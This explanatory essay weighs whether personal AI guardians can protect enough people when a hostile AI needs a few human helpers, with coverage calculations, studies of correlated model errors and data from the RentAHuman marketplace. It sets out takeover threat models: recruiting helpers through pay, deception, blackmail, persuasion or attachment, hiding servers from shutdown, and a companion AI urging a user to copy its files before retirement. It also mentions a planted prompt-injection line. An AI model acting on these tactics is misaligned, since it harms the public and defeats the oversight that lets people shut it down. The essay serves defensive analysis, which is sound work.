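# Can personal AI guardians protect enough people when a hostile AI needs only a few human helpers?

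## What would a personal AI guardian do, and why might a hostile AI need human helpers?

A personal AI guardian is an AI system that works for one person and checks the messages, offers and requests that person receives for manipulation or fraud. Spam filters and scam-warning apps already do a small part of this. Some writers on AI risk want to go much further and give guardians to people in general, as protection against a *hostile AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues aims harmful to people, whether its own or a human operator's.

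A hostile AI might plan and write better than any person but still lack a body and a legal identity. It would need a *helper* for whatever it could not do itself. A helper is a person who does something the AI needs done, knowingly or not. *Recruitment* is getting a person to act as a helper, by pay, deception, pressure, persuasion or attachment. Guardians are partly a defence against recruitment, and how well they defend against it depends on how many people have them.

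### What a guardian would do

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed one version of a personal AI guardian in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In its bleaker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin accepts the fast progress for the sake of argument, but objects that only one side gains the new powers, while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today.

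One danger he considers is persuasion so effective that a critical mass of people see no need to defend themselves. He proposes a more fragmented information ecosystem and "defensive AI" that runs on a person's own device and is explicitly loyal to that person. A super-persuader would then face a person aided by an analyzer only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He names as a present-day pilot Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone and checks web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. An analyzer able to follow a superhuman argument would have to be far more capable than that app, and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that anyone in the scenario could build one in time.

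*My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) shows how a guardian might work in practice. Buterin runs a model small enough for a high-end laptop that reads his email and Signal messages. It can write to him freely but needs his approval to message anyone else. For a cryptocurrency wallet, he would let perhaps $100 a day through without asking. His general rule is that a risky action needs approval from both the human and the model, and that the human can override the model only slowly or with some trouble. The reasoning is that the two fail in different ways. People are absent-minded and do not study databases of past scams, while models make odd mistakes and fall for attacks designed against them, so tricks that fool both should be rarer than tricks that fool either one. How much rarer depends on the attacker, who can search for tricks that fool both.

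Buterin tested his system by asking the model to send an email that was in fact a scam. The model refused the first time and on the second told him to reconsider. That is encouraging, but he tried only twice, with a crude scam, and he expects cleverer ones. The same model gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km (it is actually 2,768 km), and Buterin concedes that local AI is still far too weak for many of the tasks he cares about.

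*Guardian Angels* (2025, revised June 2026), an essay by Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, proposes a personal AI guardian that would screen every message for attacks. Branwen got the idea from a great-aunt who deliberately kept her voicemail full because there were too many phone scams and she no longer trusted herself to handle calls. Her daughter screened everything for her. Branwen asks why anyone should expect to do better than the great-aunt once AI systems write the scams, and proposes that the guardian take the daughter's place. The attacks it would screen for include "ecosystems of synthetic media", in which many fabricated sources back one another up.

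Branwen's design is more ambitious than Buterin's. The guardian would imitate one particular person, learning their values and preferences from their emails, chats and notes. It would keep learning, whereas an ordinary chatbot's weights stay frozen after training. When unsure, it would ask its user and train on the answer, so that over time it would need to ask only a few hard questions a day. Branwen speculates that this design would also resist malicious instructions. A general-purpose chatbot will act for anybody and has trouble telling its user's instructions from other text, so it can end up carrying out a command contained in a malicious web page or email. (Buterin's post includes a joke example, a line telling any AI reader to send off all the money it can reach.) A guardian built around one owner's wishes should treat such a command as a strange thing that somebody wrote. In mid-2026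 the prototype was still exploratory, and Branwen knew of no company selling an acceptable guardian.

Buterin and Branwen disagree about where the guardian should run. Buterin wants it on the user's own machine, because a cloud service would hold an intimate record of the user's life and could later exploit or sell it. Branwen also worries about privacy but calls local models a dangerous temptation, because houses lose power, thieves and relatives can get at the hardware, and most people will never agree to run a server. Branwen would use tamper-proof cloud machines that encrypt everything end to end and can prove to the user which software is running. Buterin accepts such hardware as a fallback for work a laptop can't handle, but notes that attackers break it all the time.

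Whether a guardian runs on a laptop or in the cloud affects protection as well as privacy. A laptop model will often be weaker than the AI on the other end of the conversation. A cloud guardian can be stronger, but a flaw at one provider could leave all of its customers unprotected on the same day. That is a good reason to have many groups maintain separate scam detectors built on different principles, as Buterin also asks. Both kinds of guardian cost money, so not everyone will have one.

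*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a milder proposal under the same name. Its "guardian angels" flag when someone may be about to do something they would seriously regret, then help them think it over. Together, the proposals give a guardian four tasks: read incoming content, flag what looks wrong, delay risky actions, and advise.

Forethought also cautions that close relatives of these tools, which it calls "fallen angels", would manipulate or constrain their users, and that people can make choices that they fully endorse but that are bad for the world. The second caution matters a great deal for recruitment. A guardian loyal to its user can protect that user from deceit, but it has no deception to correct if the user understands what the hostile AI wants and wishes to help. Branwen's version, which takes its values from its owner and deliberately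 has no ethical code from the manufacturer, might even assist such a user.

### Where an AI would still need a person

A hostile AI could be dangerous without a body. Imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down Earth's civilisation but can reach it only through the internet. They could earn money, break into computers, and hire or deceive people on Earth. Few governments would consider them harmless just because they couldn't land here. A large number of capable AI systems would be in much the same position.

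A hostile AI could do some of its work without human helpers. Renting server time rarely requires anyone to turn up in person, and a program can sign a contract electronically or pose as a customer. Fewer jobs need a human than it first seems, and the number will shrink further. The remaining jobs require at least one of four things: a human body, a legal identity, physical access or an insider's authority. Someone has to be physically present to collect a parcel or plug in a machine, at least where no robot is available. Passing a bank's identity check or owning a building requires a legal identity. A person with physical access can get past a locked door into a laboratory or server room. An insider is needed when an organisation will act only on a particular employee's word, such as to approve a payment or switch off a monitoring system.

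Human helpers matter most to a hostile AI that people can still shut down. Such an AI runs on other people's computers, and the owners can turn it off once they understand what it is doing. It would naturally want machines outside their reach. Human helpers could rent or buy the premises and servers in their own names. The authorities would have trouble noticing because everything would belong on paper to ordinary people or companies, and the operation might look like a small trading firm that spends a lot on computing.

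### Five routes to a helper

The simplest way to recruit a helper is to pay one. A freelancer accepts a fee to set up some computers in a rented office and never learns who the client is. Everything in the offer can be true, and the freelancer may have no reason to ask questions. A guardian that looks only for lies would let the offer through. To catch it, the guardian would have to judge what the job was for.

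Deception is the route that existing scam filters cover best. In Branwen's example, a caller pretending to be from the tax office tells an elderly person to pay a fine in gift cards. The person becomes a helper by supplying money, but believes it is going to the tax office.

Pressure can make people do things they know are wrong. For example, an engineer might approve a request because a blackmailer has obtained their private messages and is threatening to publish them. The guardian may well recognise the blackmail, but the engineer may not follow its advice.

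Persuasion changes what a person believes or wants. For example, an official might become convinced that an AI system would govern better than elected politicians, and so leave a safeguard switched off. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests, as a hunch, that much of this persuasion may consist of highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. Every sentence could then be true, so Buterin's analyzer would have to supply the missing evidence, which is much harder than checking a link.

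A hostile AI can also recruit people who are attached to it. For example, a lonely man who has talked to the same AI companion every evening for years might copy its files to a private server because it told him that the company plans to retire it. He may not care about its larger aims. He is also unlikely to want a guardian, since he would see it as a stranger interfering with a friend.

Real cases will mix these. Someone who first takes a small fee may later give in to a threat to reveal the payment, and a believer may also need money. But the differences matter because guardians are most useful when the helper would refuse if he understood what was going on.

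### How few helpers are enough?

The worry that guardians will protect too few people assumes that a hostile AI needs some human helpers, but only a few. That assumption could be wrong, because the AI might need none or might need many.

A hostile AI may not need human helpers. By the time Consensus-1 attacks in AI 2027, it has its own factories and drones, and human cooperation matters little. Buterin says successful defence depends on three conditions: local authorities that are not the AI's puppets must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack those defences all at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. Guardians help mainly with the third. If robots or hacking can do everything human helpers would have done, it makes no difference whether a tenth of the population has guardians or all of it.

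Hacking may get harder, though. Buterin expects software security to favour the defender eventually, because developers will use the same AI tools as attackers to find bugs before release. If he is right, attackers will have more reason to target people instead of software, and guardians will matter more.

The premise could also fail if a hostile AI needs far more than a few helpers, as *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues. It imagines an AI that is very good at shaping beliefs but runs in only a handful of large data centres, where people could still shut it down. The essay considers it too risky for the AI to win over only the small circle in charge of it. The organisation would split unless all the important people were won over at about the same time, and even if they were, legislators, the public and other states could still act once they became alarmed. The AI would do better to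 build a movement so large that switching it off became politically unthinkable. Some followers would worship the AI, others would take the religion as a metaphor for a partnership that brings prosperity, and a few cynics would join because they expected the AI to win.

The essay calls its scenario very uncertain, and the scenario depends on AI progress stalling for a long time at an awkward level, with one system well ahead of its rivals. The essay is still persuasive about political safety, because three bribed technicians cannot protect an AI from a frightened parliament. It is less persuasive in arguing that a few helpers are useless. An AI that wants hidden servers is trying to avoid parliament's attention, and a few discreet people would be better for that than a crowd. A movement would also make it easier for the AI to find those few people, since some of a million sympathisers will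 have keys and passwords.

Whether guardians can stop a plan depends heavily on how many helpers it needs, as some invented figures show. Suppose a hostile AI can approach a million people whose *susceptibility*, the probability that an approach turns an unprotected person into a helper, is 1 percent. Without guardians, it would gain 10,000 helpers. Now suppose half of the million have a guardian that never fails. *Coverage*, the share of a population that has a working guardian in use, is then 50 percent. The other half million are the *coverage gap*, the people without a working guardian, whether because of cost, lack of access, lack of skill or refusal, and 5,000 of them would still become helpers. That is too few for a plan that needs 8,000 helpers but more than enough for one that needs three. Real guardians would also fail to stop some approaches. If their *leak rate*, the share of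 otherwise successful approaches that still succeed when the target has a guardian, were 10 percent, the protected half would add another 500 helpers.

It also matters which three people the plan requires. Almost any adult can rent an office, but perhaps only a dozen can approve a change at a given power station. Buterin thinks it would be very difficult to get everyone to adopt defensive AI on a short timeline, and suggests that protecting the direct decision makers (politicians, civil servants, programmers and others at certain companies) may be enough. That is sensible if the danger lies in their decisions, or if defenders can tell in advance whose authority an attacker will want. But it does little to stop an attacker from recruiting people for tasks almost anyone can do, such as renting the office.

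The example so far treats each person's risk as separate, which is probably wrong. Guardians might push attacks from protected people onto unprotected ones (*displacement*), leaving the unprotected worse off than if nobody had a guardian. Or protected people might report what they see and make attacks harder everywhere, which would lower the risk for unprotected people too (*spillover protection*).

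The coverage problem is that a guardian protects only the person who has one, so a hostile AI that needs only a few helpers can look for them among people without guardians. Guardians solve this problem only if those people are too few, or too hard to recruit, for the AI to get the helpers it needs.

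## How much of a population must be protected when a few helpers are enough?

The share of a population that guardians must protect depends on how many people a hostile AI can approach, how susceptible they are, how often guardians fail and how many helpers the plan requires. We can calculate the average number of helpers the AI would gain, and then the chance that it gains enough. If the plan needs only one helper and almost anyone could fill that role, guardians must protect nearly everyone, but a plan that needs even five helpers is much easier to stop.

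### The expected number of helpers

Call the number of people the AI approaches *N*, their susceptibility *p*, the coverage *c* and the leak rate *e*. Without any guardians, the AI would gain *Np* helpers on average. Guardians split the population in two. The people without one, a share 1 − *c*, supply *Np*(1 − *c*) helpers. The people with one would have supplied *Npc*, but only a share *e* of those approaches still succeeds, which leaves *Npce*. Adding the two groups gives the expected number of helpers, *L*:

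*L* = *Np*[(1 − *c*) + *ce*]

Suppose a country has 10 million people, and one in 100,000 would agree to help a hostile AI if approached. *Np* is then 100, so an AI that approached everyone would recruit 100 helpers on average if nobody had a guardian. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real susceptibility depends on what the AI asks for and offers.

If 90 percent of the population has a guardian that never fails, *L* falls from 100 to 10. This would work very well against ordinary fraud, where each victim loses their own money, so 90 percent fewer victims means roughly 90 percent less harm. But it would do almost nothing to stop an AI that needs one person to rent an office, because the AI would still have ten candidates.

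The formula assumes that people with and without guardians are equally susceptible. If the people easiest to recruit are also the least likely to have a guardian, *L* will be higher than the formula gives.

### From an average to a chance

If the average number of helpers is ten, the actual number will vary by luck, just as a town that averages three house fires a year will have one in some years and six in others. The Poisson distribution is the standard way to describe such counts when many people each have a small chance of doing something and one person's choice doesn't affect another's. The chances can differ from person to person. If the average is *L*, the probability of exactly *j* helpers is *L*<sup>*j*</sup>*e*<sup>−*L*</sup>/*j*!, where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not the leak rate.

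The chance that the AI finds no helpers is 2.718<sup>−*L*</sup>. At 90 percent coverage, *L* is 10 and this chance is about 1 in 22,000, so the AI is almost certain to find at least one.

To keep the chance of even one helper under 5 percent, the chance of none must be above 95 percent, which requires *L* to be below 0.051. The country started with an expected 100 helpers, so coverage has to reach 99.95 percent to bring *L* that low. If the plan needs five helpers, the defenders can tolerate up to four. The probabilities of zero through four helpers must then add up to more than 95 percent, which requires *L* to be below 1.97, or coverage of about 98 percent. The same calculation works for any number of helpers.

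| Helpers the plan needs | Highest tolerable *L* | Coverage needed | People who can go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 99.95% | 5,100 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 99.6% | 36,000 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 98% | 197,000 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 94.6% | 540,000 |
| 50 | 39 | 61% | 3.9 million |

*Illustrative: 10 million people approached, susceptibility of 1 in 100,000, guardians that never fail, and a chance of success for the AI of at most 5 percent.*

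The share of the population that must be protected drops quickly as a plan requires more helpers, because the AI is much less likely to get several helpers than one. When *L* is 0.5, the AI has a 39 percent chance of getting at least one helper but only about 1 chance in 6,000 of getting five or more.

The 5 percent limit is arbitrary, but a looser one would not reduce the coverage needed by much in the one-helper case. Even a 50 percent limit would require 99.3 percent coverage.

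The last column of the table, the tolerable *L* divided by *p*, is more informative than the percentages because it doesn't depend on the size of the population. Against a one-helper plan, this example allows at most about 5,100 unprotected people, whether they live in a country of 10 million or are scattered over a world of eight billion. For the whole world, that would require 99.99994 percent coverage. An AI that can work over the internet in any language, and can use a helper who lives anywhere, has a pool of potential helpers closer in size to the world's population than to one country's. The number who can go unprotected is also inversely proportional to susceptibility, so it would rise to 51,000 if susceptibility were ten times lower and fall to 510 if it were ten times higher.

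Childhood vaccination suggests how hard such coverage is to reach. *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage* reports that about 92.5 percent of American kindergarten children were vaccinated against measles in the 2024–25 school year, even though schools require the vaccine. In the example, flawless guardians with that coverage would still leave the AI an 87 percent chance of finding five helpers. Coverage of 98 percent would be a remarkable achievement for a product that people have to choose, set up and keep switched on, and 99.95 percent is not a realistic target for voluntary adoption.

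### The floor that leaks impose

Real guardians will miss some approaches. Suppose everyone in the country has a guardian and each stops 99 percent of the approaches that would otherwise have succeeded, so that the leak rate is 1 percent. Even with no coverage gap, *L* is still 100 × 0.01, or 1. The AI then has a 63 percent chance of getting enough helpers for a plan that needs one, but only a 0.4 percent chance for a plan that needs five.

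Turning the formula around shows the limit. If *L\** is the highest tolerable average for a given plan, then the coverage required is

*c* = (1 − *L\**/*Np*) / (1 − *e*)

When the right-hand side exceeds 1, no amount of coverage is enough. In the example, this happens for a one-helper plan once guardians miss more than about one successful approach in 2,000. For a five-helper plan, coverage can still be enough at leak rates up to nearly 2 percent, and a 1 percent leak rate raises the required coverage only from 98 to 99 percent.

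Better engineering may not reduce the leak rate to zero, because some helpers will knowingly side with the hostile AI. If one in a hundred would-be helpers does so, the leak rate will not fall below 1 percent unless guardians act against their own users.

The formula also shows where effort would help most. At 90 percent coverage and a 1 percent leak rate, ten of the expected 10.9 helpers come from people without a guardian and only 0.9 from leaks, so improving the guardian for people who already have one would make little difference. At 99 percent coverage, the two sources are about equal. A guardian that covers everyone but misses 5 percent of the approaches that would otherwise succeed leaves five expected helpers, half as many as a perfect guardian that covers 90 percent of people.

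### When the helper must hold a particular post

When the AI needs helpers in a particular post, it has far fewer people to approach, but it can spend much more effort on each of them, which raises their susceptibility.

At the power station, only a dozen people can approve a change. If each has a 1 percent chance of giving in, the AI has an 11 percent chance of recruiting at least one, and seven perfect guardians would bring that under 5 percent. If weeks of tailored effort raise each person's chance of giving in to 10 percent, leaving even one person unprotected puts the risk above 5 percent. All twelve then need guardians, but those guardians could miss up to 4 percent of the approaches that would otherwise succeed. That is about eighty times the miss rate that would be acceptable across the whole country against a one-helper plan. An employer can issue twelve guardians and check that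 people use them. This is the best case for Buterin's suggestion that protecting the people who make the critical decisions may be enough.

It works only if the AI needs that power station. If any of 1,000 similar stations would do, the AI can approach 12,000 people, and even if only 1 percent of people are susceptible, only about five of the 12,000 could go without a guardian. The defenders have to count everyone, anywhere, who could do the job, and that may be many more people than any one employer sees.

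A plan that needs helpers in different jobs is easier to block. Suppose the AI needs both a person to rent an office and an engineer at one particular station. If the two recruitments are independent, their chances multiply. If the AI is almost certain to find a renter but has only a 5 percent chance of finding an engineer, its chance of finding both is about 5 percent. The defenders can then concentrate on protecting the station's engineers and leave potential renters unprotected, provided that the AI has no other plan that works without such an engineer.

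### One flaw, many users

So far we have assumed that guardians fail independently of one another. If millions of people use the same flawed product, that assumption is false and the Poisson calculation no longer applies.

With everyone in the example country covered, a 1 percent leak rate could arise in two ways. Each guardian might independently miss 1 percent of the approaches that would have succeeded. Or there might be a 1 percent chance that the AI has found a flaw that defeats every copy of the product, which otherwise stops every approach. The average number of helpers is 1 in both cases. The AI's chance of getting any helper is 63 percent if failures are independent, but only 1 percent if they come from a shared flaw. However, a shared flaw would give the AI about 100 helpers at once, which independent failures would practically never produce.

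A single product therefore makes disasters rare but large. Splitting the market among several products does not clearly help against plans that need few helpers, because the AI only has to break the weakest product. If ten equally popular products each have an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one is broken. That product's million users would supply ten helpers on average, more than enough for a plan that needs five. Giving users different products limits how many people one flaw exposes but raises the chance that some product is flawed, so it helps against a plan that needs fifty helpers and can be harmful against one that needs two.

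The 1 percent figure is also optimistic for any product on general sale, because an attacker can get a copy and test messages on it in private until one works.

Using different detectors inside each guardian is more promising. If a message has to get past two detectors, and each independently misses 1 percent of approaches that would otherwise succeed, only 1 in 10,000 of those approaches gets past both. At full coverage, the expected number of helpers falls to 0.01 and the chance of at least one falls to about 1 percent. False alarms increase, because either detector can hold up a harmless message. The benefit also shrinks if the detectors make the same mistakes. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 0.5 percent of those approaches get past both, and the chance of at least one helper is still 39 percent.

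Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so better models won't necessarily make more independent detectors.

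A guardian's verdict on a message is more like a yes-or-no forecast than an exam answer, and models' errors seem to overlap more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* scored GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. Possible causes include overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning on human feedback. Some of the questions may also have been in the training data, which makes the correlation harder to interpret.

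In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed the raw answers with a program much like the one that makes zip files. If two models' texts compress well together, they share patterns. They corrected the measure for which characters each model used, and checked it against the models' shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. Similarity of meaning did not help on its own, with corresponding figures of 0.141 and 0.139. A guardian maker could use such a test to choose a second detector,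 which would be better than just buying one from another company.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* points out that how much correlation researchers find between models depends on what they count as independence. Two models may agree on a wrong answer because they resemble each other or because the question would mislead anyone, and different baselines classify these cases differently. The distinction matters less for a guardian, because a message that would mislead any detector gets past both detectors whether or not the shared failure counts as correlation. A bigger concern is that these studies used fixed questions that nobody had designed to defeat two models at once, while a hostile AI would look for messages on which the detectors fail together.

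### Asking again

The example has the AI approach each person once, but messages are easy to send, and it could try ten times with different offers. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success, ten rounds would multiply the expected number of helpers by ten. Only about 510 people in the country could then go without a guardian if the plan needed one helper.

That is probably too pessimistic about people. Someone who has refused nine offers is likely to refuse the tenth. At the other extreme, one person in 100,000 might agree to anything while nobody else would ever agree. In that case, asking unprotected people again would not recruit any more helpers.

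A hostile AI could still get past the guardians by repeating its attempts. Suppose everyone has a guardian with a 1 percent leak rate, and each message has an independent chance of getting through. After ten attempts on each person, the share of those willing people whom the AI reaches rises from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. *L* rises from 1 to almost 10, and the chance of at least five helpers rises from 0.4 percent to 96 percent, although nobody has become more susceptible. A leak rate measured on single messages can therefore greatly understate the risk. A guardian might prevent this rise if it remembered earlier attempts and treated the tenth strange job offer with more suspicion than the first.

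Real people are somewhere between the two extremes, since a person who is content today may lose a job next month. An AI that keeps trying has more chances to reach people when they might agree to help.

### Why vaccination can stop short of everyone

Vaccination programmes protect whole populations without reaching everyone, but AI guardians would have to protect 99.95 percent of the population because a hostile AI reaches people differently from a disease.

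Fine, Eames and Heymann set out the standard reasoning in *"Herd Immunity"*. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the number of people whom a typical case would infect if nobody were immune. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is 4, one case leads to four and then to sixteen. If three-quarters of the population is immune, three of those four infections fail and each case leads to only one more. If a larger share is immune, the outbreak shrinks and dies out. The threshold for immunity is therefore 1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>. For measles, *Sustaining herd immunity against measles* (Amadi, Vänskä and colleagues, 2026) uses an *R*<sub>0</sub> of 10 to 15, which gives a threshold of 90 to 93.3 percent. Finland has kept first-dose coverage at about 95 percent or above and has had no measles epidemics for decades.

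An unvaccinated Finnish child is safer because the virus has to travel through other people to reach her, and most of them will not pass it on. A hostile AI can write to her directly, without going through her neighbours' guardians. If she has no guardian herself, she is as exposed at 99 percent coverage as she would be if nobody had one, unless the protected people do something more, such as raising the alarm. Fine and colleagues similarly point out that a vaccine that prevented illness but not infection or its spread would give no indirect protection.

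The two thresholds nevertheless have the same form. If a vaccine blocks a share *E* of transmission, the required vaccination coverage is (1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>)/*E*. The guardian formula replaces *E* with 1 − *e* and *R*<sub>0</sub> with *Np*/*L\**. Vaccines therefore have a leak-rate floor too. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* calculates that a 95 percent effective vaccine needs about 88 percent coverage when *R*<sub>0</sub> is 6 and almost 100 percent when it is 19.

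The number that takes the place of *R*<sub>0</sub> differs in size. In the worked example, it is about 51 for a five-helper plan and about 1,950 for a one-helper plan. It also doubles when the AI approaches twice as many people, whereas measles does not become more contagious just because a country has more people.

Tetanus is a closer comparison. The bacterium lives in soil, enters through wounds, and does not pass from person to person. In *Notes from the Field*, Campbell, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe four American children who caught it in 2024. None had received any tetanus vaccine, and they spent between 8 and 45 days in hospital. High vaccination coverage keeps such cases rare in the United States, but it did not protect these four. Campbell and colleagues write that herd immunity is not a feasible strategy against the disease.

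Recruitment resembles tetanus in how it reaches people, but differs in how many it can hurt. *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* explains that a tetanus vaccination benefits only the person who gets it. A recruited helper, however, may harm everyone, as an epidemic can.

Herd immunity would matter again if helpers recruited other helpers. In the hypothetical mass movement in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, each convert might win over several more, and guardians would reduce that number as vaccines reduce the number of people each patient infects. If each convert would otherwise bring in four others, perfect guardians for three-quarters of the population would stop the movement from growing. They would not stop the first few converts, just as Finland still gets an occasional imported case of measles. Such cases are a minor problem for a health service trying to prevent epidemics,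 but one convert would be enough for an AI that needs a single helper.

### Weakest links and total effort

Economists distinguish protection that adds up from protection that is only as good as its weakest part. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells the example Jack Hirshleifer used to introduce this distinction in 1983. The inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods everyone. Safety here is a public good, shared by everyone whether or not they contributed, and the smallest contribution sets its level.

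Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's distinction to the reliability of computer systems, using city walls as an example. In the total-effort case, the defence depends on a wall's overall strength, and so on the combined work of all the builders. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point, where the enemy will come over. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters. According to *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability (2022)*, software involves all three: one careless developer can introduce a bug, finding bugs depends on the combined work of the testers, and the design depends on the best architect.

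Varian then asked how much effort people would make if each weighed only their own burden and benefit. Under total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the burden does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated person, so that person's effort determines how safe everyone is. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can contribute very easily. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds contributing very hard. The coverage formula leads to the same conclusion about weakest-link systems, since at any fixed percentage of coverage a larger population contains more unprotected people.

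The weakest-link description fits a plan that needs only one helper, when almost anyone could fill the role. In the example, the chance that the AI finds nobody is practically zero at 90 percent coverage, 37 percent at 99 percent and 95 percent at 99.95 percent, so nearly all the benefit comes from protecting the last 10 percent of the population. The description also fits systems such as power grids. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* notes that the failure of any one component may be enough to disable such a system.

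Total effort is the better description when the plan needs many helpers. If it needs fifty helpers, raising coverage from zero to 50 percent cuts the AI's chance of success from near certainty to about even, and raising it to 61 percent cuts that chance to 5 percent. Every guardian contributes, and it doesn't much matter which people have one. A plan that needs five helpers falls between total effort and weakest link, but much closer to weakest link.

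The attacker's efforts follow the best-shot rule. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest in which the defending group is only as strong as its weakest member, while the attacking group is as strong as its best. A hostile AI that sends a million different offers is in the attackers' position, because one good offer makes up for all the bad ones. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the side with the lower cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain has the advantage. The attacker gives up if the defender has this advantage, but if the attacker has it, the defender must make the greatest effort possible and still faces attacks. The AI is also in a strong position because its messages cost almost nothing to write.

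Brooks objects that the island is a poor example of the theory it is meant to illustrate. An islander could build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever the neighbours do. The objection partly applies to guardians. A guardian protects its owner from fraud and blackmail even if nobody else has one, but it can't protect them from a blackout that begins when a hostile AI recruits someone else. People will buy guardians to protect themselves from fraud and blackmail, so those with little money to steal may have the least reason to buy one, although any of them could still rent an office for a hostile AI.

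## Can AI systems already get people to act for them?

AI systems can already hire people for lawful work and persuade them to do small lawful things, such as sign a petition or give a few pence to charity. These are some of the ways a hostile AI might look for helpers, but nobody has shown an AI recruiting people for a harmful plan of its own.

### A marketplace for AI employers

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can pay people to do things for them. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). An agent can search worker profiles by skill, location and price, post a task, and release the payment from escrow once it has proof of the work. RentAHuman's page *Hire humans for any task* advertised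 more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026. The site had already reported 539,000 registered workers two weeks after launch, so most of the profiles date from then. Signing up carries no obligation, so the number of profiles probably reflects curiosity more than willingness to work.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. They could tell how each listing was posted because the site's server gives accounts a different kind of identifier depending on how they connect. Of the listings, 204 came through an ordinary web browser. The other 99 (32.7 percent) came through connections meant for software; 52 used a key that lets a program post, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

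Software thus posted a third of the listings, but that software was not necessarily an AI acting on its own, since a person can write a listing and have a script post it. Conversely, an AI operating a web browser would look like a person, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7 percent as a minimum for automated posting. They also found signs that many of the 99 listings were posted without a person involved at the time. The busiest account, which used three display names including "Claude", posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another system advertised for people to phone a public library and report its opening hours. It asked for the answers to be sent to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests that a program was waiting for them, since a person would have no reason to give that address.

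*Hire a human*, an El País article from October (Pérez Colomé, 2026), suggests there are far fewer AI employers. The founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. The article's figures come from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, for which YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 records on 31 May and kept the 779 that actually advertised a task. Of these, 676 (87 percent) were labelled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent or bot, and 31 by "other". The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 display names.

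The two results may seem contradictory only because the label is a poor guide to who posted a listing. Users or the platform set it, and no one can check it with the public data. In February it read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come through programmatic channels. The real share of AI employers in May could therefore be well above the 9 percent that the labels suggest. It could also be lower, because a person can claim to be a bot. Workers can't tell whether a person, an AI or a script is paying them either.

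### How much of the work gets done

Far more people want these jobs than get them. There were at least 100 applications for every filled place, whichever of Mehta and Deshkumar's conflicting figures are correct. They write that 295 of the 303 listings were filled or partly filled, which can't be right, since they also count 168 as still open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 appears to be a number of workers. One listing can seek hundreds of people, and together the 303 offered 12,049 places, so 295 filled places would be 2.4 percent. Elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 0.8 percent, or about 96 places. It also gives two totals for applications, 29,953 and 50,953.

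An AI hiring one person for an odd job would thus have had plenty of choice, since the median listing drew 29 applications. It would not have had to pay much either. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings of about $1 million each. That median covers all tasks, although Mehta and Deshkumar's abstract presents it as the price of abusive ones. Typical prices for abusive tasks ranged from $1 for following a social media account to $60 an hour for posing as someone else at work.

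There have been fewer employers than workers. By the end of May, 404 of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's data had been cancelled. Two rival marketplaces had one listing between them at that point, and four when YeckehZaare checked again in August.

Still, some people finish the jobs. In October someone in Budapest earned $70 for holding up a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job" for two hours, though the employer was an artist trying out the site. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing didn't include a reason, and El País could not establish one. The task was trivial, but it shows that a person will go to a particular place and do a particular thing for a stranger without knowing why.

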